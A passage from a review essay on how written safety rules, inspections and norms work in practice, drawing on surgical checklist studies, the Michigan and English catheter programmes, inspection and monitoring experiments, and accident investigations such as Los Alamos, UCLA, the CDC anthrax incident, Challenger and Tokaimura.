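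The same interviews complicate Hale and Borys's case for letting staff adapt rules to local conditions. Most participants said their hospital had changed the list considerably, often to fit existing habits, and some changes removed the points where the whole team was supposed to talk. The hospitals in the 2009 study had also adjusted the list to their routines. Local adaptation is safe only if the people doing it know what each item is for, and many of the Canadian staff had received little training.

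In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic patient records, where a nurse ticks off each checklist item. On average, the records showed 89% of the items as done, while the videos showed 47%. The records showed that teams carried out the final check in 93% of operations, compared with 80% on video.

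Part of that gap comes from the counting rule. An item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently read the patient's allergy notes got no credit. The rule is fair for items meant to start a conversation. However, the staff may do worse on an ordinary day, because here they had agreed to the recording and knew the cameras were there.

Staff in some hospitals completed the checklist without discussing it. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a hospital in a low-income country where one nurse filled in the form alone, partly from a personal impression of what had happened.

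Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when the team completed it, no lower when they completed part of it and 57% higher when they skipped it. Teams probably skip a checklist most often when a patient is bleeding to death, so much of this pattern reflects how sick the patients were, and it doesn't prove that the checklist works whenever people really use it.

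The Norwegian figures support the same caution. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations before the checklist was introduced to 12.4% afterwards. The rate was 11.5% in operations where the checklist was fully used, which implies about 15% in the rest, still well below the earlier rate. Either incomplete use also helped, or complications were falling for other reasons. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies, found similarly mixed results in the wider literature.

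The recording problem is the result that applies most readily to research laboratories. A safety committee that reviews completed forms is relying on records like those in Copenhagen, but without video to check them against. The checklist's benefits transfer less easily, because the WHO could draw on long experience of what goes wrong in surgery. Even so, it is useful to ask "what could go wrong, and what would we do?" before any experiment.

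### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often place a thin tube, called a central line, in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on the Keystone project, which aimed to reduce these infections in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan. It promoted five practices: cleaning hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, using full protective coverings, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing lines patients no longer needed. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 within 18 months, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

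England tried to repeat Michigan's result with the Matching Michigan programme, which ran from 2009 to 2011. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) reported on 223 units that joined in four stages. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, almost the same as Michigan's. But infections fell just as fast in units still waiting to join, and so did infections caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Without the staged start, the programme would have looked as successful as Michigan's, which had no such comparison.

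Later evidence suggests that the Michigan effect was probably real all the same. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme did better than the trend.

Why did it work in one place and add so little in the other? Dixon-Woods and colleagues had already offered an account of Michigan in 2011. As *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* recounts, they rejected the popular story that a "simple checklist" had done it. They proposed six mechanisms:

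- pressure on each unit to conform to what the others were doing;
- a dense network of units that met and talked regularly;
- the feeling of a grassroots movement against a problem that people could solve;
- several different measures that together built commitment;
- infection figures that exposed poor performance;
- persuasion first, with an occasional threat of sanctions against laggards.

Most of these concern norms. On this account, Michigan's doctors came to see infections as failures that colleagues elsewhere had shown could be avoided, and the paperwork supported that belief.

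The researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 English intensive care units and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 units in the programme, one transformed its practices, five strengthened what they were already doing and 11 changed little. The English programme had copied Michigan's technical content but much less of its community. Michigan's units all met every six months, often staying overnight, and came to run the workshops themselves. English staff went to two training events, and few joined the conference calls. The five practices were already familiar in England, because the health department had been promoting nearly the same list since 2007. A government agency ran the programme, and one senior doctor said it had been "dumped on top of us from above".

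This explanation is plausible, but there are two reasons to treat it with caution. First, the researchers worked out the six mechanisms after the Michigan result was known, and nobody had measured norms in Michigan beforehand. Second, the English trend fits poorly with the idea that norms were the main cause. By 2009 English hospitals had been through years of mandatory infection reporting, targets and inspections, which many staff found harsh, yet infections fell by about 60%. If the government's campaign caused the fall, formal pressure in England achieved roughly what peer pressure achieved in Michigan. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that units can achieve good practice in different ways.

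Measurement may also explain some of the difference. The Michigan project asked specialists who did not work in the units for infection counts, whereas English units chose their own methods. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) notes substantial variation in how the units detected and reported infections.

The nearest equivalents in a laboratory are its routine jobs, such as loading a centrifuge. Michigan's most persuasive tool was that each unit could check its infection rate every month and compare it with its neighbours'. Even for routine jobs, a laboratory could not do this, because it might go for decades without an infection it could count. It would have to count something more frequent, such as spills.

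### Inspections, sensors and fines

The checklist studies provide little evidence about enforcement, since hardly anyone was penalized for skipping an item. The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the comparison group.

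Because this study used random selection, it can separate the effect of an inspector's visit from the reasons for the visit, which observational records from university inspections cannot do. It is the strongest single piece of evidence that enforcing written rules from outside prevents harm. It is less clear how the inspections prevented harm, as an inspector may have got a guard fitted to a machine or frightened a manager into holding more training. The result also concerns ordinary injuries, which happen often enough to count, and is not direct evidence about rare accidents that could harm people outside the building.

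Sensors can monitor staff continuously, whereas inspectors visit only occasionally. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that used electronic badges to track whether each staff member cleaned their hands. Compliance rose substantially after tracking began, then gradually declined over the three and a half years of data. Units with higher compliance beforehand gained more. In units that later stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its level before the badges.

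That last result suggests that monitoring had damaged something that used to make people clean their hands unprompted. Economists call it crowding out when a formal incentive weakens the informal motive it was meant to support. The classic demonstration comes from outside safety research. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

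A small extension of the reasoning about self-enforcing norms covers these cases. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain G, and that guilt and disapproval cost the person N. People keep the rule if

G ≤ N.

Now add a penalty with an expected cost F, and let N′ be whatever guilt survives once the penalty exists. People keep the rule if

G ≤ N′ + F.

The penalty backfires if the guilt it removes, N − N′, is larger than the penalty itself, F. If the penalty then ends and the guilt doesn't return, people comply only if G ≤ N′, so behaviour ends up worse than at the start. This fits both the day-care centres and the hand-hygiene units. The California employers faced serious penalties, so F was large, and they may have felt little guilt to begin with.

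Neither study proves that the norm itself had weakened. Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation, that parents learned from the fine that the worst that could happen to them was mild. Nurses may have come to rely on the badge as a reminder and forgotten more often without it. The researchers in the badge study also did not choose at random which units stopped monitoring.

Crowding out is not inevitable either, since Med Laboratory's radioactivity log seems to have strengthened the group's own norm. Unlike a log entry, a fine seems to settle the matter once it is paid. A late parent who has paid owes the teacher nothing, whereas the person who caused the spill in Med Laboratory's oven still had to face colleagues. If a university charged laboratories a modest fee for each safety violation, well-funded groups would probably just pay it, as the late parents did in the day-care experiment.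 Retraining, or losing access to the isotopes for a month, is harder to treat as a price.

Safety offices often tighten supervision after an incident and relax it a year later. If Staats and colleagues' hand-hygiene result holds in laboratories, that could leave people more careless than if nobody had intervened. A safety office should probably choose a level of monitoring it can sustain.

### What kind of inspection laboratory workers prefer

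One experiment on enforcement did use laboratory workers, but it tested their preferences, not their behaviour. Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023) surveyed staff of 35 clinical laboratories in Chengdu, China, and analysed 188 people's answers in *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*. Each person saw pairs of imaginary inspection schemes and chose the one in each pair that would make them more willing to follow the safety guidelines. The schemes varied in who inspected, how often, whether the day was fixed or random, how workers heard the result, and what consequences followed.

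Workers cared most about the consequences of an inspection. They favoured retraining after a bad result and recognition after a good one, and they disliked schemes with no consequences. They preferred monthly inspections and disliked inspections held only after an accident. They most preferred to be inspected by a member of the safety committee.

Qin and colleagues report that the best scheme would raise compliance from 25.86% to 74.54%, which sounds like a spectacular result. The figures do not mean that. Each feature of a scheme has an estimated score, the scores add up to a total U, and the reported percentage is

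P = e^U / (1 + e^U).

The basic scheme, with a weekly visit by the laboratory director on a fixed day and no feedback or consequences, has a U of about −1.05, which gives 25.86%. The best scheme has a U of about 1.07, which gives 74.54%. Because of how the researchers coded the features, a U of zero describes an average scheme. The percentages therefore estimate how often a worker would choose a given scheme over an average one, not the share of workers who would follow the rules, which the study did not observe.

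The workers fell into two groups. The larger one responded strongly to retraining and recognition and was put off by outside experts. The smaller, in which permanent employees were overrepresented, cared little about consequences, disliked inspections by their own group leader and, if anything, leaned toward outside experts. If senior scientists are like the permanent staff in Chengdu, the inspections that suit newcomers may not influence the people who set a laboratory's norms. That is a guess, since clinical laboratories mostly do routine tests for hospitals and the split is based on 188 people's answers to hypothetical questions.

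A university the size of Eastern has enough laboratories to test this guess in a trial that randomly assigns them to different kinds of inspection or to the existing schedule. The researchers would need to measure something that laboratories could not tidy up before an inspection, such as spills from hidden dummy samples, which other researchers have already counted in clinical laboratories. They would also have to keep measuring after the inspections stopped, because that was when the hospital units got worse.

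## Accident investigations

Spills and workplace injuries are frequent enough to count, but nobody can run a trial on nuclear chain reactions or shipments of live anthrax. Most knowledge of such events comes from official investigations that reconstruct what the written rules required, what staff did and how harm resulted. Staff relied on unwritten practice that failed at Los Alamos in 1946, UCLA in 2008 and the US Centers for Disease Control in 2014, while approved procedures failed at Dugway Proving Ground and NASA. At a Japanese fuel plant in 1999, the company had written an unapproved shortcut into its own manual, and workers then departed even further from the approved procedure.

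### Hand skill at Los Alamos

On 21 May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was showing a colleague at Los Alamos how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. A beryllium shell around the core reflects escaping neutrons back into it, so the core gets closer to criticality as the two halves of the shell come together. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes how Slotin lowered the upper half with his thumb in a hole at the top and one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell slipped and closed. Slotin flipped the upper half off almost at once, which stopped the reaction, but he had received about 2,100 rem, several times a lethal dose. He died nine days later. The other seven people present received between 37 and 360 rem.

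Experimenters could keep the halves apart more safely with spacers, but according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), Slotin preferred to remove them and use the screwdriver. The physicist Enrico Fermi had warned him that he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing this.

The written rules did not forbid Slotin's experiment. Nine months earlier, Harry Daghlian had dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto the same core and died 28 days later. He had been the only experimenter present, so the laboratory banned solo work on hazardous experiments. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, found no evidence that it had adopted any fuller set of procedures. The ban kept experimenters from working alone but did not address the cause of Daghlian's accident, since people could still assemble by hand something that one slip would make critical. Slotin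 complied with the ban because others were present.

Malenfant reproduces a memorandum that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote a week after the accident. Nobody had planned the demonstration. Alvin Graves, who meant to do similar experiments while Slotin was away, asked to see one, and Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. He then went back to his own work, assuming that Slotin "knew how far he could go safely". In *The blue flash*, Wellerstein (2016) suggests that the audience and the hurry made a slip more likely, but calls this speculation.

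Colleagues should be able to challenge a breach they can see. At Los Alamos, several experts were in the room with the hazard, and Schreiber thought all but two of those present knew enough to object. None did, because they trusted Slotin on his reputation. Sailors on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, by contrast, had a duty to stop work when they saw a danger, whoever was in charge.

Schreiber expected little from new rules, since people had "nominally complied with" the old ones. He wanted several people to review each plan in advance, with any of them able to veto it, and he suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. The laboratory went further and banned hand assembly. Paxton (1983), in *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site*, recounts that crews then worked by remote control from a quarter of a mile away, following written procedures approved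 by managers, and that any crew member could stop an experiment. Radiation from these experiments killed or disabled nobody in the next 35 years.

One of the later written rules shows how precise a procedure can be. It uses the multiplication, M, the factor by which an assembly increases the neutrons from a small source. As the assembly approaches criticality, M grows without limit and 1/M falls toward zero. Crews plot 1/M as they add material, and until they switch to fine controls, no step may cut it by more than half. If 1/M is 0.1, the next step may take it no lower than 0.05 and the one after that no lower than 0.025, so the crew cannot pass zero by surprise. People may be present only while M is 10 or below, unless the crew has shown the arrangement to be safe. Malenfant (1983), in *Operating Procedures for the Pajarito Site Critical Assembly Facility*, nonetheless writes that safety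 depends on people, and that rules at best guide "one skilled in the art".

In April 1952, two people independently made a calculation error, and the crew broke regulations by not plotting the graph that would have exposed it. They stacked one uranium plate too many and set off a burst about five times as large as Slotin's. Nobody received any radiation because everyone was a quarter of a mile away. The written procedures are therefore hard to credit as the main reason for the 35-year record. Much of it was due to the distance, which protected people whether or not they followed the procedures.

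### A missing coat at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician in a UCLA chemistry laboratory, was transferring tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, from one sealed container to another. It spilled from her syringe and set fire to her synthetic sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey 2022) reports that two months before the accident, the university's safety staff told Patrick Harran, the professor in charge, that people in his laboratory were not wearing the lab coats required by law. Nobody corrected this, and the safety staff did not go back to check.

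The training was just as informal. Baudendistel's *Investigation Report*, written for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, lists violations including failure to train employees in chemical safety and failure to require suitable clothing. The senior researcher who, by Harran's account, had trained Sangji told investigators that he might have given her "general guidance" but could not recall any formal training. His own technique went against the detailed instructions that the manufacturer sent with every bottle, so even a careful apprentice would have learned an unsafe method from him.

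Sangji's death is weaker evidence against the coat norm at Med Laboratory than it first appears, because scientists there put on a coat for anything they thought especially dangerous, and this chemical would surely have qualified. But such a norm protects a newcomer only if somebody tells her which chemicals are dangerous, and at UCLA nobody was clearly responsible for that.

Prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies, though neither case went to trial. The university told each laboratory to assess its hazards and specify protective equipment, and it promised closer follow-up of the riskiest laboratories, as Chemistry World reported in *Regulators find deficiencies in university's safety procedures, training and recordkeeping*. But when Cal/OSHA reviewed the university's procedures in August 2009, it found that UCLA had still not implemented its policies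 on protective clothing and training, according to the Daily Bruin (2012). Cal/OSHA fined the university about $68,000 in February 2010. About two months later, more than a year after Sangji's death, the chemistry department required its researchers to wear flame-resistant coats.

### Anthrax at the CDC

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a biosafety level 3 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* says the aim was to test a quick way to identify species with a mass spectrometer. The laboratory then sent the extracts to level 2 laboratories, whose staff believed the bacteria were dead and took no special precautions.

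On 13 June a colleague noticed anthrax growing on a plate that the scientist had prepared to check that the extract was sterile. CDC monitored about 75 staff and gave them antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. CDC later testified that the material on the plate had been treated for only 10 minutes, compared with 24 hours for the samples that left the laboratory, so the growth did not show whether staff had been in danger. The agency concluded that exposure to live anthrax was extremely unlikely, though not impossible, and nobody fell ill.

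The scientist had borrowed the treatment from another CDC laboratory. The agency's reviewers found that the most important failing was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. The laboratory also had no written procedure for proving that the material was dead before sending it out. In a second incident that year, CDC's influenza laboratory contaminated a sample with the H5N1 bird flu virus. CDC concluded that a scientist had probably departed from established practice and that this team, too, had no approved protocol for its work. The agency learned about the contamination late because staff did not fully understand the reporting requirements.

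These cases fit the prediction that process rules protect better than detailed instructions when the work is new. A colleague required to review the plan would have needed only to ask how the scientist knew the spores were dead.

CDC closed the influenza laboratory and created a single point of accountability for laboratory safety, as Occupational Health & Safety reported in *CDC Director Closes Flu Laboratory* (2014). It also stopped level 3 and 4 laboratories from sending out biological material until a working group had approved each laboratory, according to an agency release that DoveMed (2014) republished. The group was a stronger check than a new instruction alone because it could refuse permission.

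### Approved methods that failed

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, had a written method for killing anthrax, which the CDC laboratory lacked. Staff irradiated the spores with gamma rays, cultured part of each batch to check that nothing grew, and shipped the batch as dead. In May 2015 a company laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these shipments. Dugway had been sending such samples to laboratories across the United States and abroad for about a decade. When the Defense Department tested the batches still in storage, about half contained live spores.

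A Defense Department review committee found no single cause for Dugway's shipments of live anthrax. It noted that scientists had published too little on how to kill anthrax spores reliably and test whether they were dead, and that military laboratories used different methods. A later Army investigation also criticized complacency among Dugway's leaders. But even a technician who followed the method and completed the paperwork correctly could have shipped live anthrax.

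Simple arithmetic shows how a culture test can mislead. Suppose that n live spores remain, scattered at random through a batch, and that staff test a fraction f of it. The chance that the test finds none of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If staff test 5% of a batch in which ten spores survive (invented figures), the test misses all ten about 60% of the time. About 59 spores would have to survive for the test to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Repeating the test on many batches produces a long run of clean results, which staff may take as proof that the method works. The Pentagon halted shipments and put the Army in charge of biosafety for all military laboratories that handle such agents.

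A Russian nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk had a similar weakness. Workers cleaned uranium fuel rods in chemical baths under a process that the plant had standardized 13 years earlier. The rules fixed the number of rods, the temperature and the timing, but nobody had to measure the uranium in the used liquid, because the shape of the vessels was supposed to prevent a chain reaction. In 1996 staff found 5.5 kilograms of solid deposit in one vessel. They did not search the others, mainly because the safety limits for those vessels did not require it. In May 1997 deposits in two vessels with bulging walls set off a series of chain reactions, which caused no significant exposures. The plant had also broken a rule by switching to more highly enriched uranium without consulting the regulator, but following the daily procedure perfectly would not have revealed the build-up.

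### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint sealed by two rubber O-rings. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging these seals. Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced how they and their managers came to accept the damage, and coined the term normalization of deviance for it. The process went roughly like this:

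1. After an early flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They reported the damage formally as a risk.
3. They ran tests and calculations, and concluded that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, with the second ring as a backup.
4. Engineers and managers formally accepted the risk. The damage they had analysed became part of what they expected from a normal flight.
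5. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
6. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and not with the original design, and went through the same steps again.

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had seen erosion of the primary O-ring on 14 of the 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident, including nine of the last ten. Some backup rings had also eroded. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle. This put a formal constraint on launching, but managers waived it each time. One of them said afterwards that because NASA accepted and expected erosion, nobody still treated it as a problem to fix before flying again.

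Step 5 is the weak point, because a safe return is poor evidence that the risk is small. If each flight has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. If p is 4%, or one loss in 25 flights on average, that chance is about 38%, so NASA could easily have had its record with a shuttle that dangerous. The record is consistent at the usual 95% level with any risk up to about 12% per flight.

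On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued for a delay. The forecast was about −1°C, and they lacked the data to show that the rings would seal below 12°C. Managers asked them to prove their case. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) describes this as a reversed burden of proof, since engineers previously had to show that a flight was safe and now had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan also stressed an unwritten norm. NASA's engineers prided themselves on backing their arguments with numbers, so a worry based on a few cold flights sounded unprofessional to them.

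The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster blamed a flawed decision process and criticized managers for not passing the engineers' objections to the top. Vaughan found that the waivers that looked like safety violations were a formal procedure that managers had used correctly, so she gave up her initial suspicion that people under schedule pressure had knowingly broken the rules. In her account, the pressure still mattered because it shaped what people regarded as a reasonable risk.

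Theories of drift describe practice moving away from written rules that stay the same, but at NASA the written rules changed along with practice. A written procedure preserves the original standard only if people cannot use that procedure to revise the standard. This complicates the case for quick revision at the American nuclear plants, where crews could get a faulty instruction corrected within hours. Those corrections let crews do the job properly, whereas NASA's revisions redefined the damage as acceptable without changing the joint. A reviewer can tell the two kinds of revision apart by asking what evidence, beyond the lack of accidents so far, supports a change.

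NASA redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and reorganized its safety oversight before it flew again in 1988. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem months before the accident. Sedlar and colleagues cite researchers who found that reported anomalies declined before both disasters and who attribute the decline to normalization. Engineers probably fixed some faults as the shuttle matured, which would also reduce the reports, so the trend is only suggestive of normalization.

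### A shortcut in the company manual

JCO, a company in Tokaimura, Japan, made uranium solution for an experimental reactor. A narrow column loses so many neutrons through its sides that a chain reaction cannot start in it, but the same amount of solution in a wide tank keeps more of them. JCO's licence therefore specified narrow vessels and limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium. What the workers did in September 1999 differed from the licence at two stages:

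| Stage | Licensed procedure | Company manual | What workers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the uranium powder | Dissolving vessel | 10-litre steel buckets | 10-litre steel buckets |
| Collecting and mixing the batches | Narrow storage columns | Narrow storage columns | Wide precipitation tank |

Using buckets saved about an hour. Using the tank was far more dangerous, but it was convenient because the tank had a stirrer and the tap under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers. On 29 September three workers poured four batches into the tank. The next morning they added two more and had almost finished pouring the seventh when the radiation alarms went off. The tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the batch limit.

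The reaction continued for about 20 hours, helped by water in the tank's cooling jacket, which reflected neutrons back into the solution. Teams working in short shifts outside the building drained the jacket and then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. The two workers who had been pouring died 82 and 210 days after the accident. About 200 residents had to leave their homes.

The unapproved manual did not tell anyone to use the tank, so it was not the direct cause of the deaths, but it probably had a subtler effect. JCO had replaced a licensed step with a quicker one that no outside expert had examined, and the manual made the change look official. Workers who used it could not tell which steps someone had analysed and which were merely convenient. They also had little reason to think that changing one more step would be a different kind of decision. This is an inference. The factors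 McLaughlin and colleagues list are the company's poor understanding of criticality at every level, its pressure to work efficiently, and the belief, which the regulator shared, that such an accident was not credible.

An outside official reviewing JCO's manual might also have missed the danger, because the site's licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible. The site had no proper criticality alarm system or neutron detectors of its own. Writing a practice down does not make it a checked procedure unless someone who understands the hazard has asked how each step could fail. After the accident, the Japanese government cancelled JCO's licence, and parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies before the end of the year.

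Equipment again offers a more dependable remedy. McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed all 22 known criticality accidents at plants that process nuclear material in Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan, and all but one involved liquids or slurries. Russian plants had replaced more than 95% of their wide vessels with safely shaped ones by 1968. Accidents fell from about one a year in both Russia and the United States around 1960 to roughly one every ten years in the two countries combined. Companies had also hired criticality specialists and adopted written standards by then, so the new vessels do not explain the whole decline.

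### Hindsight and selection

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the earlier decisions look worse. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also judge the same conduct more harshly after a bad result. In an experiment that Caplan, Posner and Cheney published in 1991, 112 anaesthetists rated the care in 21 cases of patient injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

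The two assessments of Slotin's accident differ in a similar way. Schreiber, a week afterwards, thought Slotin had not been criminally negligent and had provided wedges as a safety device. Malenfant, 50 years later, wrote of a "cavalier disregard" for safety and called the managers negligent. Malenfant had half a century of criticality standards to compare them with, but Schreiber was a friendly witness who shared responsibility for what happened. Even basic facts remain unsettled. Wellerstein, working from archive documents, concluded that Slotin took out the spacer just before the slip, and the guard's account in Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes Slotin using the screwdriver to remove the spacers. Malenfant places the guard outside the room, but Schreiber and the guard himself place him inside.

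The purpose of an investigation also influences its findings. Baudendistel was investigating a possible manslaughter charge, so his job was to look for broken rules and the people responsible. CDC and the Defense Department were reviewing their own laboratories. Investigators can easily find a broken rule in any workplace with many rules, and it gives them an explanation and an obvious recommendation. McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind every one of the 22 plant accidents, which suggests that an investigator who stops at the first violation will usually miss other causes.

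Selection is a harder problem than hindsight because better judgement cannot correct it. Investigators study the occasions that ended badly and seldom look for the same conduct on days when nothing happened. The missing coat very likely made Sangji's burns worse, so it was a cause of her death in the ordinary sense, but it was almost useless as a warning sign. The Los Angeles Times reported in *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire* that inspectors had faulted other laboratories in the same building for missing or inadequate safety gear. Scientists at Med Laboratory worked without coats most of the time. Unusually, the cockpit audits provide the comparison with uneventful days that accident reports lack.

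Research on normalization of deviance has the same weakness. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases, found 147 publications and kept 33 that applied the idea to high-risk industries, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The recurring themes were production pressure, organizational culture, growing familiarity with risk and a lack of bad consequences. Most of the 33 papers were conceptual, and the reviewers did not grade their quality because the usual tools do not suit such work. Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they cite it as consistent evidence that these dynamics operate in every sector examined. Because the review selected papers that used the concept, it was bound to find the concept, and it cannot show how many organizations tolerated similar deviations for decades without an accident, or stopped them in time. Barkett and colleagues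 are more careful about their own case studies of Challenger and two other disasters, which they say establish how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Schreiber's memorandum asked for a complete account of every critical assembly, including those that went well, if possible with a running commentary on a wire recorder and a film or still camera. He wanted this partly so that the laboratory could identify the safe assemblies and relax the restrictions on them. These records would also have shown how often Slotin and others had left out the shims without an accident.

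## Inspection records, surveys and audits

Safety inspectors visit laboratories whether or not there has been an accident, so their records, unlike accident reports, cover ordinary days. The records show which rules people break and whether they stop once told to.

### Rule-breaking that outlasts inspections

Basbug and colleagues analysed inspection records from a research university in the eastern United States. The records cover 236 laboratories in nine departments, each inspected twice a year from 2006 to 2010. Each laboratory always had the same inspection team, and every team used the same protocol and form, so changes in the records should reflect changes in the laboratories. After each visit, the professor in charge received the findings and instructions to fix the problems. The inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, including untidiness, faulty fume hoods and missing lab coats.

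Tenured professors, who hold permanent posts, ran 182 of the laboratories, and untenured professors ran the other 54. The tenured professors' laboratories had about 2.3 more violations on average, even though untenured scientists need publications to keep their jobs and so might be expected to neglect safety to save time. The gap was about 2.9 after the researchers allowed for the laboratory's size, department and publications, and for the professor's age, background and years at the university. The researchers appear to have counted violations per laboratory per year. If so, the gap is large, because the average works out at somewhere above four.

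Laboratories with more research money also had more violations, though this effect was smaller. Basbug and colleagues measured funding on a logarithmic scale and estimated a coefficient of 0.66. If they used natural logarithms, a laboratory with twice the funds of another has on average

0.66 × ln 2 ≈ 0.46

more violations a year, or about one extra every two years.

Basbug and colleagues also checked whether the same laboratory did worse in years when it had more money. This is a better test because it removes all fixed differences between laboratories, such as a professor's temperament. The estimate was similar, at about 0.8, but was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They call the hypothesis confirmed, which somewhat overstates the evidence.

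Attitude is only one possible reason for the pattern. A count of violations treats a missing sign the same as a faulty hood. Well-funded laboratories probably keep more chemicals and equipment, so inspectors have more to find. The researchers controlled for the number of people in a laboratory but not for its floor space, and Huising and Silbey observe that scientists who win large grants often hire more people than they have benches for. Crowding would produce violations even under a conscientious professor.

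The claim that violations persisted after feedback rests mainly on 105 interviews with safety staff. One coordinator described a laboratory that had the same inspection findings for several years. When the department's safety committee stepped in, the professor said he had kept getting the reports "but I didn't think they were important". He became more involved after that, though he still needed prodding. Another professor, whom a coordinator called "sort of untouchable", held a prestigious chair and left everything to a laboratory manager, who gave safety training the lowest priority.

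According to the inspectors, some professors denied that the rules had anything to do with safety. Others accepted the rule but disputed the finding, for example, by saying that there wasn't much waste in the containers. Others told a student or technician to deal with it and did not check. Basbug and colleagues did not interview any professors, so the study lacks their account. They stress that the resistant group was a small part of the faculty.

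Inspectors began with reminders and explanations, and as a last resort threatened to involve someone more powerful. In one department, laboratories that had failed repeated inspections received a third letter, warning that the university would close the laboratory if the next inspection found any problems and that federal funders would then hear about it. The letter always worked. Yet the researchers could find no case in which the university had closed a laboratory over safety, only over financial misconduct or scientific fraud. The threat worked because professors believed it, and it might stop working if they learned of this record.

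One coordinator got further with a department head who had been skipping the annual online training. The coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he took it. The department head commented on the text as he went, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested a better way to handle biological waste. No safety office could do this for everyone, but it might be able to for the few who refuse the training.

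Tenured professors are the most likely to stay, so the reasoning about self-enforcing norms implies that they should follow norms best. But a professor with a permanent post and a large grant needs little from a safety coordinator, and so loses little by annoying one.

### Why the consequences did not reach professors

Eastern University, where Huising and Silbey did their fieldwork, closely resembles the university in the inspection study and may be the same one. Its settlement with the EPA required it to describe the consequences of departing from its procedures. A committee of academic leaders, lawyers, safety staff, laboratory managers and professors negotiated for hundreds of hours. Two pages of guidelines grew into a twelve-page document that graded incidents:

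| Grade | What counts | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unintentional, isolated lapse with no harm or immediate risk | Discussion, oral warning or retraining |
| Moderately serious | A limited repeated failure, or an isolated one that poses moderate risk | Oral or written warning, review by peers, a written plan, suspension of the activity |
| Very serious | A persistent failure, or one that is intentional or causes significant harm or risk | A hearing before a university committee, loss of the right to buy hazardous materials, closure, dismissal |

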